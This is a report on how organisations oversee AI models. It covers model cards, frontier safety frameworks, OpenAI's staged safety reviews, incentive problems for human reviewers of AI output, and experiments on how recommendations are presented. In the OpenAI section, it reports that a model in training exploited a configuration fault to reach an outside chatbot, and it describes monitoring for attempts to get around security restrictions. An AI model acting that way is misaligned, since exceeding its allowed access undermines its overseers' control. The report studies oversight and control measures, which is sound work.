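Written rules mostly leave companies to decide how their teams learn about a model, so the best public descriptions come from the companies themselves. Their documents are evidence of their commitments but not of what their staff do. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, which is a short description of a model and its limits (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A company can also have a sound process that it never publishes.

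### Five documents that tell teams about a model

A team that wants to build or buy a model usually starts by filling in an intake form, which covers the business need, the data the model would use, where staff would see the output, the main risks and the project's sponsor. The committee that approves projects reads the form, and the risk team can use it to start an inventory entry.

Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes how a hospital committee could score AI proposals. The committee scores each one on strategic fit, data readiness, fit with existing work, risk, financial return and sponsorship. It rejects any proposal that fails a minimum condition and adds up the weighted scores of the rest. Proposals with a high total go ahead, those with a middling total wait for reassessment, and the committee rejects the others.

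A weighted total can hide a serious risk. Suppose the committee scores each heading from 0 to 10, where 10 is best, weights them equally and approves any proposal that averages at least 7. A proposal with 2 for risk and 9 for everything else averages 7.8 and passes. To prevent this, the committee needs a minimum score for risk alone.

Intake forms also miss uses that nobody thinks of as new, such as the home insurer's renewals team borrowing the claims model's fraud scores. The insurer could fix this by requiring a form for each use case instead of each model.

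Developers can describe a model in a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Joseph's version covers the model's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses, with advice on using it. The main readers are project teams, validators and the risk team, but product managers should read at least the parts on purpose and limits. At the home insurer, the product team could have learned from the card that the vendor had never tested the model on claims for electric-bike batteries.

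Staff who act on individual recommendations need a shorter document, a user guide that explains where the output appears, what information the model used, when to doubt the output, and how to reject it or report a problem. In Joseph's second example, a model marks possible nodules on lung scans, and radiologists get a quick-reference guide to viewing the marks, accepting or rejecting them, and sending feedback.

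A change notice goes to the same people and covers what is different about a model, when the change takes effect, how it affects the output and whether the old guide still applies. In the lung-scan example, some radiologists complained that the model marked tiny nodules of no clinical importance, so the technical team adjusted its threshold to remove those marks. The radiologists who complained knew about the adjustment, but a colleague who didn't might assume that the model still marked tiny nodules and that a scan without marks had none. A manager who tracks the number of marked scans would also need the notice, because the drop might otherwise look like a change in the patients.

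When a model fails, staff need an incident notice covering what went wrong, when it started, which outputs it affected and what to do in the meantime. Joseph outlines a daily or weekly check that compares the model's accuracy and input data with a baseline. If any measure moves too far from it, the system opens an incident and alerts the data scientists, the product team and the model's clinical owner. If a safety measure fails, the system returns to an earlier version or hides the model's output from staff.

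That list of recipients omits the nurses who use the predictions. They may already have planned around last week's faulty predictions, and hiding the new ones would not correct those plans. Joseph handles this better in the lung-scan example, where radiologists get an alert if the model is down and has not processed a scan. Without the alert, an unprocessed scan would look the same as one on which the model found nothing.

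### A hospital's length-of-stay model

Joseph's most detailed example is a model that predicts how many more days each patient will stay in hospital. Nurse managers and discharge planners use it to arrange help early, such as a bed in a rehabilitation unit. The system runs the model every night on data from patients' electronic records, including diagnoses and laboratory results. In the morning, the predictions appear on a dashboard that the nurses already use. Each prediction is labelled as AI-derived and shown with a confidence estimate and the main factors behind it, such as a lack of support at home.

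The hospital's AI governance council reviewed the model before launch. In Joseph's framework, such a council includes clinical leaders, data scientists, lawyers, compliance staff and security specialists. The hospital's council found that the model was a few percentage points less accurate for patients in "several minority service lines", and the data scientists rebuilt it with more information. The council told staff to treat predictions as a prompt to review a patient's case and never as the sole reason for a discharge. The hospital also appointed clinical owners who could stop use of the model if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns.

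Staff at each pilot site attended training and received a one-page user guide with the model's inputs, example scenarios and answers to common questions. Trainers encouraged them to challenge predictions that made no sense. If the model predicted a much longer stay than they expected, for instance, they could call a meeting about that patient's care. Some nurses worried that managers would blame them when a patient stayed past the predicted date. Hospital leaders replied that they would not use the model to evaluate individuals. Other companies could put a similar statement in their user guides, because a reviewer who fears blame for disagreeing with a model has a reason to follow it.

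The dashboard also had a feedback button, which staff used to report that the model did not account for social problems such as a lack of transport. The technical team passed this on to the council.

Joseph reports results for 3,184 hospital stays in four units between June and August 2025. By the sixth week, 78% of case managers were using the predictions. More than 90% of the staff who answered a survey after training said they understood the tool's purpose and how to use it. For patients with complicated discharges, the average stay was about 5–10% shorter than each unit's earlier average.

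The model's predictions accounted for 41% to 58% of the variation in length of stay (an R² of 0.41 to 0.58). Typical error, measured as root mean square, is proportional to √(1 − R²), so the model's error was between √0.42 ≈ 0.65 and √0.59 ≈ 0.77 times the error from predicting the average stay for everyone. This reduction of roughly a quarter to a third is useful for planning, but many individual predictions are still far from the actual length of stay.

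The user guide should make that clear. The pilot results do not support the wording Joseph suggests for staff, that a model of this kind identifies likely long stays with "around 80 percent accuracy", because R² is not a rate of correct answers. Nurses who read that figure may trust the predictions too much.

The pilot is weak evidence that the arrangements work. It had no randomised control group, and the hospital introduced training, regular staff meetings and extra attention from managers at the same time as the model. Any of these could have shortened stays. Joseph also describes the setting as a single hospital in one passage and a 48-hospital system in another, and calls the cases "illustrative". The usage figure includes everyone who looked at the predictions, whether or not they thought about them critically. Joseph gives no example of a clinical owner stopping the model, so it is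 unclear whether one would.

The council's own risk assessment also had a gap. The council expected no serious harm from wrong predictions, because staff would either review a patient unnecessarily or fall back on their normal routine. But staff who get used to the predictions may stop following that routine. If the model then wrongly predicts a short stay, they may start looking for a rehabilitation bed too late.

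### How AI developers describe their internal controls

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks. The frameworks are useful for comparing how companies assign internal review, because each developer has to decide who is responsible for a risk, who can challenge management and who audits the process. They will not help a bank judge whether a model makes good loan recommendations.

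Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. A score of 0% means a company did not mention the criterion, 50% that it gave some detail but left important gaps, and 100% that it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

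Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so a low score alone does not show that a company is careless. They also calculated that a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 companies would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. Most of the missing governance provisions therefore already exist in some company's framework.

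Several governance criteria correspond to second-line and third-line duties. One is a central function that coordinates all AI risk management. The median score for this was 0%. Nvidia scored highest, at 50%, for having teams assigned to risk management, though it did not specify their exact roles. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on having people who can challenge management's decisions, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. The criteria also cover reporting systems and board oversight. Anthropic, for example, committed to sharing summaries of its model evaluations with its board.

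Microsoft's framework scored 18% overall and 25% for governance, but its scores on individual items varied widely, from 0% to 75%.

| Item | Microsoft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | 75% | Highest of the 12 |
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% | Same as five other companies |
| Internal audit | 50% | Highest of the 12 |
| Executive risk officer | 25% | Anthropic scored 75% |
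| Escalation procedures | 10% or less | Nvidia scored 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | G42 scored 90% |

Microsoft gives named senior executives authority over risks, but it describes no committee where they would decide together and says little about how an urgent problem would reach them. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define that person's duties. By contrast, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, lists the members of its governance board: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

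Microsoft's 0% means only that its framework contains no such committee. The researchers deliberately excluded other documents and internal practice, so the company may have one that it describes elsewhere or not at all. They also checked whether a company had made a promise, not how good the promise was, so a company could score well for external audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise.

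California can now fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. This gives companies more reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make weaker ones by writing "may" instead of "will".

Some of the frameworks have changed since the assessment. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an additional governance framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. In August, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The scores are best read as a record of what the companies had promised by 2025, not as a current ranking.

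### OpenAI's review panel and staged releases

OpenAI's main review panel is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI commits to not deploying it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

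OpenAI's advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, so the group cannot block a release by itself. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having this group, which shows that a well-described panel can score highly without having the final say.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays twice and on many other occasions had asked for more information before its final review. This testimony is better evidence of effective challenge than a written policy, but it is hard to judge how strict the committee is without knowing how many releases it reviewed.

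On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a further set of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now divides work on its most capable models into three stages: research in isolated systems, use by its own staff, and release to outside customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to a new stage, and reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage.

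The move to staff use matters because it gives the model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal Slack messages. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before a public release, the company runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from staff use. It publishes the results in a system card, which is similar to a model card. It also has outsiders test its most capable models.

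OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which screens the actions the AI proposes and refers potentially dangerous ones back to the user. This saves staff from approving every step, though the screening can miss dangerous actions.

Reviews before each stage cannot catch every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed for long tasks failed in ways the company's earlier tests did not cover. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited use by staff, suspended staff access and built new tests before restoring it. Staff use gave OpenAI a chance to find the problem before customers did, but it also exposed the company's systems to the model.

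In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now automatically stops a research job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

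Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives staff a way to raise a problem without relying on their manager, but the group consists of company leaders, who may have reasons to keep an embarrassing incident private.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI has not yet reached this standard, which it calls an aspiration, and is still working on a framework for it.

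### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

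By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance.

If the companies keep these commitments, they will fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, particularly in outside audit and board oversight. But a company could meet the deadline and still have the internal team report to the manager responsible for launching new models, or give the team no power to stop a release. Microsoft, which scored highest for internal audit, is not a signatory.

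The companies have not agreed a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not started.

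## What formal reasoning says about separate reviewers and their incentives

Companies that appoint safety teams and auditors assume that people outside a project will catch what its own staff miss. Whether these reviewers do so depends on who has the job of checking, whether checking is worth their effort, and whether their mistakes differ from everyone else's.

### The argument for three lines

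Schuett wrote his defence of the three lines model with AI developers such as OpenAI in mind, but most of it applies to deployers too. He starts with gaps in risk coverage, which can arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each assume that the other handles it, or when the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time. At the hypothetical home insurer, the project team might assume that the risk team tests the claims model for bias, while the risk team assumes that the vendor does. Assigning duties explicitly exposes some of these gaps, and internal audit looks for the rest.

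Schuett cites several moderate or severe cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in response to the possible objection that such gaps in coverage are rare or minor. He concedes that no public data link these cases to such gaps. He considers both able, willing staff and an organisation chart necessary, though sceptics might say that the staff matter more.

Schuett's argument about the board is more convincing. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Internal audit gives them a separate source, and the board can act on what it learns, even by replacing the chief executive. External auditors could also inform the board, but they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and they usually see the company only at one point in time. Critics respond that internal auditors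 in other industries often intervene too late or side with management. Schuett blames how companies set up their audit teams and whom they appoint, so by his own account, merely having an internal audit team guarantees little.

Other critics object that extra layers add cost, bureaucracy and duplicated work. Schuett accepts that overlap can waste labour but prefers too much overlap to too little where a failure could be catastrophic.

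He found little evidence of any effect, and all of it concerns internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is weak support because a manager may feel safer after an audit even if the risk has not fallen.

### Why more reliable AI makes checking harder to motivate

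A person assigned to check AI's recommendations may not do it carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, a US business school, studied this problem with an economic model in 2025. They found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

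Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version under the following assumptions:

- The AI gives a wrong output with probability p.
- The worker chooses how much effort to spend on checking. More effort catches more errors but costs the worker more.
- The employer cannot see this effort and pays according to whether the final outputs are correct.
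- The worker knows the pay rule and the AI's error rate, and weighs only pay against effort.
- The worker never changes a correct output into a wrong one.

A simplified example, not taken from either paper, shows the problem. Suppose a check costs a claims reviewer c = $2 in time and effort and always reveals an error if there is one. If the insurer pays a reward for each error found, the reviewer earns it only in the share p of files where the model is wrong. The reward must therefore be at least c/p to cover the cost of checking on average.

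| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Minimum reward | Average pay per file if the insurer rewards errors found | Average pay per file if the insurer rewards correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $2 | $20 |
| 1% | $200 | $2 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

The last column corresponds to the paradox. If the insurer can see only whether the final decision is correct, a reviewer who skips every check still gets paid for the 999 files in 1,000 that the model gets right. Checking a file raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by only 0.1 percentage points, so the insurer has to offer $2,000 per correct file to make a check that costs the reviewer $2 worthwhile.

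Paying only for errors found looks far cheaper, but at a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer who checks 25 files a day would wait an average of 40 working days for a reward. Most people would want higher average pay to accept such an irregular income. Reviewers would also have a reason to report errors that aren't there, so someone would have to verify each report.

Yin and colleagues prove that no pay rule based only on the accuracy of final outputs avoids the problem. This includes bonuses for a high average score and random spot checks of finished work, because the AI is usually right on the spot-checked files too. With a simple payment per correct output, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For more complex rules, they prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, if the worker is indifferent to risk. When the error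 rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum rises a hundredfold for the simple payment but only threefold for the more complex rules, so a more complex rule might make the problem much milder.

A company that leaves its rewards unchanged can end up with more errors after it buys a better model. Suppose the insurer pays $30 per error found, and each check costs the reviewer $2. A check earns $3 on average when 10% of suggestions are wrong, but $1.50 when 5% are. Reviewers who used to catch every error would stop checking, and the share of wrong decisions would rise from zero to 5%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar sudden drop in effort once the AI's reliability passes a threshold. The economist Susan Athey had earlier shown in theory that better AI can hurt a firm if people put in less effort. A firm might therefore leave a person in charge even when the AI would decide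 better, as Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* explains.

Reviewers may also defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who follows the AI whenever working out the answer takes more effort than the likely improvement is worth. For example, if a reviewer would be right 92% of the time and the AI 90%, and a right answer is worth $50 more to the reviewer than a wrong one, working independently gains the reviewer $1 on average. A reviewer who values the effort saved at $2 would therefore follow the AI.

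According to Wharton, a rational company might respond to the paradox by delaying advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is a model with predictable weaknesses. Suppose the claims model makes ten errors in 1,000 files, and nine are among the 100 files with missing photographs. The error rate in those files is 9%, so a reward of about $22 per error would be enough. As long as reviewers know where the model fails, the insurer could have them check only those 100 files and accept about one error in the other 900.

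### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer show workers a deliberately wrong AI output in a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus for each one they correct. The expected reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, even if the AI rarely makes its own. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of files and pays $100 for each one caught, the average bonus of $2 per file checked covers the $2 cost of checking, even when the model is almost perfect. The insurer pays at most $2 per file on average in bonuses, and must also prepare the errors.

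Reviewers must not be able to recognise a planted error without doing the check. The insurer could alter genuine suggestions, which is easy to do in large numbers but can produce mistakes that look unnatural. It could also reuse real errors that the model made and staff corrected, which look natural but are limited in supply. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

The insurer can also use planted errors to measure a reviewer's attention, which it can't do from the override rate alone. If it plants 50 errors and the reviewer catches 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. At a natural error rate of 0.1%, the insurer would need about 50,000 files to get 50 real errors, and would still have to identify them.

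The detection rate helps the insurer estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewer found seven real errors, there were probably about ten, so about three reached customers. The accuracy of this estimate depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the insurer will overestimate its reviewers. The insurer also has to intercept any planted rejection that a reviewer misses, or a customer with a valid claim will be refused because of a test.

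Yin and colleagues ran simulations that combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items people should label. This cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated workers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings are not evidence of how real employees would respond.

### What a risk team can detect by sampling

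Risk teams often check a sample of finished cases because they can't check them all. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, the team needs 299 cases at a 1% error rate and 2,995 at 0.1%. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

A team that reviews 100 files a month has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in a given month if the model's error rate is 1%, but less than a 10% chance if it is 0.1%. Several clean months are therefore weak evidence that a model is highly reliable. Even 299 clean files only suggest that the error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a company that decides 100,000 claims a year could still make close to 1,000 wrong decisions.

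These figures assume that the team recognises every error in its sample. If it notices only half of them, it needs 598 files instead of 299. Errors concentrated in a small group are even harder to find. If the hypothetical bank's loan model makes errors only for self-employed applicants, who are 5% of the total, and gets 1% of their cases wrong, the team would need a random sample of about 6,000 files from all applicants. If it already suspected a problem with self-employed applicants, it could instead draw 299 files at random from that group.

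The sample also has to be random. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for US bank examiners, allows them to pick cases by judgment but not to draw conclusions about all cases from those cases alone. A risk team that picks the largest claims may find serious errors sooner, but it can't use those claims to estimate the overall error rate.

### When a second reviewer adds little

A second reviewer catches many more errors only if the two reviewers miss different ones. Suppose each misses half of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the errors. If they miss the same errors, 50% still get through, and the insurer pays for a second reviewer who catches nothing new.

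Putting reviewers in separate offices does not make their mistakes independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two reviewers misses 20% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still misses half of all errors, but both miss 4% of the obvious ones and 64% of the subtle ones, which is 34% of the total. Reviewers who see the same misleading photograph, or each other's decisions, are likely to share even more mistakes. Reviewers can also have the same information as the AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that the economist Alex Moehring suggests pairing people with a slightly weaker AI if it draws on information they don't already have.

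Adding a second reviewer can also weaken both reviewers' incentives. If the first catches 90% of errors in files with a 1% error rate, only 0.1% of the files that reach the second are wrong. In the earlier illustration, the reward needed to motivate the second reviewer rises from $200 to $2,000 per error. The first may also check less carefully, knowing that someone else will review the file. This partly supports the complaint that the three lines create false comfort. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned that adding security forces at nuclear facilities may make them less secure.

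Using a second AI model as the reviewer avoids the problem of motivation, but AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

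Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on claims matched with their logical opposites, so that exactly one claim in each pair was true. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself, which reveals an error. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, checking for contradictions or disagreement won't reveal the error. Both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading the models' internal states instead of their answers reduced this to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate, since their errors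 were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

When a company uses one AI model to check another, agreement between them is weak evidence that both are right. The company needs a sample of cases with known answers to find out how often both models are wrong on the same case.

### What the models leave out

The incentive models describe people who respond only to pay and effort. Most claims reviewers earn a salary, and they may also care about customers, their reputation or losing their job. Wharton asserts that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but a model without such norms can't show how strong they are. Some experimental evidence suggests AI's effect on human judgment may be modest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that accurate AI predictions reduced fact-checkers' effort but made their own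 judgments only slightly less precise.

Yin and colleagues' assumption that workers never spoil a correct output also matters. Suppose the model makes ten errors in 1,000 files, and a diligent reviewer fixes all ten but wrongly changes 2% of the other 990. This adds about 20 errors, so the insurer would have done better without the review. Tests with planted errors also need to include correct suggestions, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

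Real reviewers seldom know the AI's error rate. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who misjudge what the AI can do. Workers who overestimate it cut their effort too much, and a more capable AI can then reduce total output. Those who underestimate it still benefit from better AI, but more slowly. Telling staff how good the AI is helps most when they overestimate it. When they underestimate it, telling them may lead them to check less, which in some cases lowers the firm's profit. Experience may not correct these beliefs either, since a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, cited by Qi and Wang, shows that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

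The pay calculations also treat skill as fixed, although people who rarely work without AI may lose the ability to catch its errors. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn mainly from the AI's failures, so they learn less when the AI is more reliable. To keep their skill, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases without AI, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate at which skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. In the second case, a company that followed this rule would lose most of the time it had hoped to save.

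## Experiments on how a recommendation is presented to its reviewer

Companies decide what to call the model on screen, whether to include written reasons with its suggestions, and whether to let reviewers question it about them. Researchers have studied the effects of each choice.

### The "AI employee" label

Some companies give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisational chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The manuscript is preliminary, so its figures may change. Krass gives a public account of the main results for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

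About a week after the survey, the researchers asked the managers to check up to five documents in 20 minutes. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets, all with built-in errors. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups and told each group something different about who had drafted the documents. They told one group that they had used an AI tool, another that they supervised "ALEX-3", an AI employee on their department's organisational chart, and the third that they supervised Alex, a human employee with the same place on the chart. About a third of the managers surveyed did not complete the task and 44 failed an attention check, which left a final sample of 813.

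The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of errors that a manager flags, and precision is the share of flags that mark real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 16 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, eight of them correctly. Recall is 50%, precision is 80% and F1 is 0.62. A manager who flagged everything would have perfect recall but low precision, and therefore a low F1.

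Across all 813 managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average, and the other two groups did about as well.

The "AI employee" label did seem to matter among managers whose companies list AI agents on their charts. The last column of the table below is the average for the "AI tool" group plus the label's estimated effect.

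| Outcome among these managers | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for further review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The "human employee" label produced no similar drop in review quality, so the word "employee" alone probably doesn't explain the result. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work, which they must verify, but see an AI employee's output as someone else's responsibility. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. The company cannot discipline the agent, and customers cannot sue it.

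The rise in requests for further review is not necessarily bad. When asking carried no penalty, almost every manager asked. The researchers then rewarded managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. With these incentives, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers in the subgroup who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. These managers may have realised that they had checked less carefully. Asking for further review after a weak check is safer than approving the work, but it takes a second person's time.

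### Why the subgroup result deserves caution

If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 per label. Averages from groups that small vary a lot by chance.

Researchers who compare many outcomes in many subgroups will also find some differences by chance. If a label had no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result 64% of the time. Wiles and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their outcomes in advance, and they had a plausible reason to expect the label to matter more where people were already familiar with AI employees.

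The evidence is also stronger for some findings than for others. One measure of its strength is the difference between the label's effects in companies with and without AI agents on their charts, divided by the standard error of that difference, a measure of random noise. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The ratio was 2.9 for requests for further review, 2.2 for F1, and slightly below 2 for both shifts in responsibility.

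The researchers could assign labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to employers. Companies with AI agents on their charts tended to be larger, and their managers were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily AI use produced the same pattern, and none did. Some other difference between the companies could still explain the pattern.

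Besides the job title, the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the first group had "recently started using" their AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they assumed it had a good record.

The case for calling software an employee is weak. The label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, and the Financial Stability Board dropped similar language from its own advice. The home insurer could avoid the risk by calling its software "the claims model" and showing the model owner's name beside it. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with an accountable person, but their experiment did not test whether this restores careful checking.

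### Recommendations with written reasons

Many systems give reasons for their recommendations, partly because laws and regulators call for explanations. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how such reasons affected people who screened real applications. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, received more than 2,200 applications in 2024 and normally rejects about half in a first screening. The researchers picked 48 at random from the 531 entries to its health challenge and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to recommend whether each should pass.

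The 228 screeners were 72 experts connected to MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates. Each screened 10 to 30 proposals, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown timer for each proposal. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and its written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

MIT Solve's staff regarded three of the five screening criteria as objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners in the "No AI" column could not see the recommendation, so their figures show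 how often they happened to agree with it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners agreed with GPT-4 more often when they saw its recommendation. Adding written reasons increased agreement further, by about 12 percentage points, but only for rejections on subjective grounds. Experts were about as susceptible to GPT-4's influence as non-experts.

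A likely explanation is that screeners could check objective reasons but not subjective ones. If GPT-4 wrote that a proposal had no prototype, a screener could look for one in the application, but there was no single fact to look up when it wrote that a proposal was too weak to deserve further review. A well-written argument could then be enough to persuade the screener. GPT-4 generated plausible reasons along with its recommendation, and they did not necessarily show how it had reached that recommendation.

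Records of mouse clicks fit this explanation. When GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. But screeners decided how much to click, so those who already disagreed may have looked harder for evidence.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, links the higher agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria. Screeners apparently took a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation was correct.

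Following GPT-4 more often would improve decisions if GPT-4 were usually right. In the 2025 version, screeners made better decisions with either form of AI help than with none, but adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve them further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a newer version compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. In that analysis, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The two versions differ on whether AI with reasons is better than no AI, but in both, adding reasons did not help.

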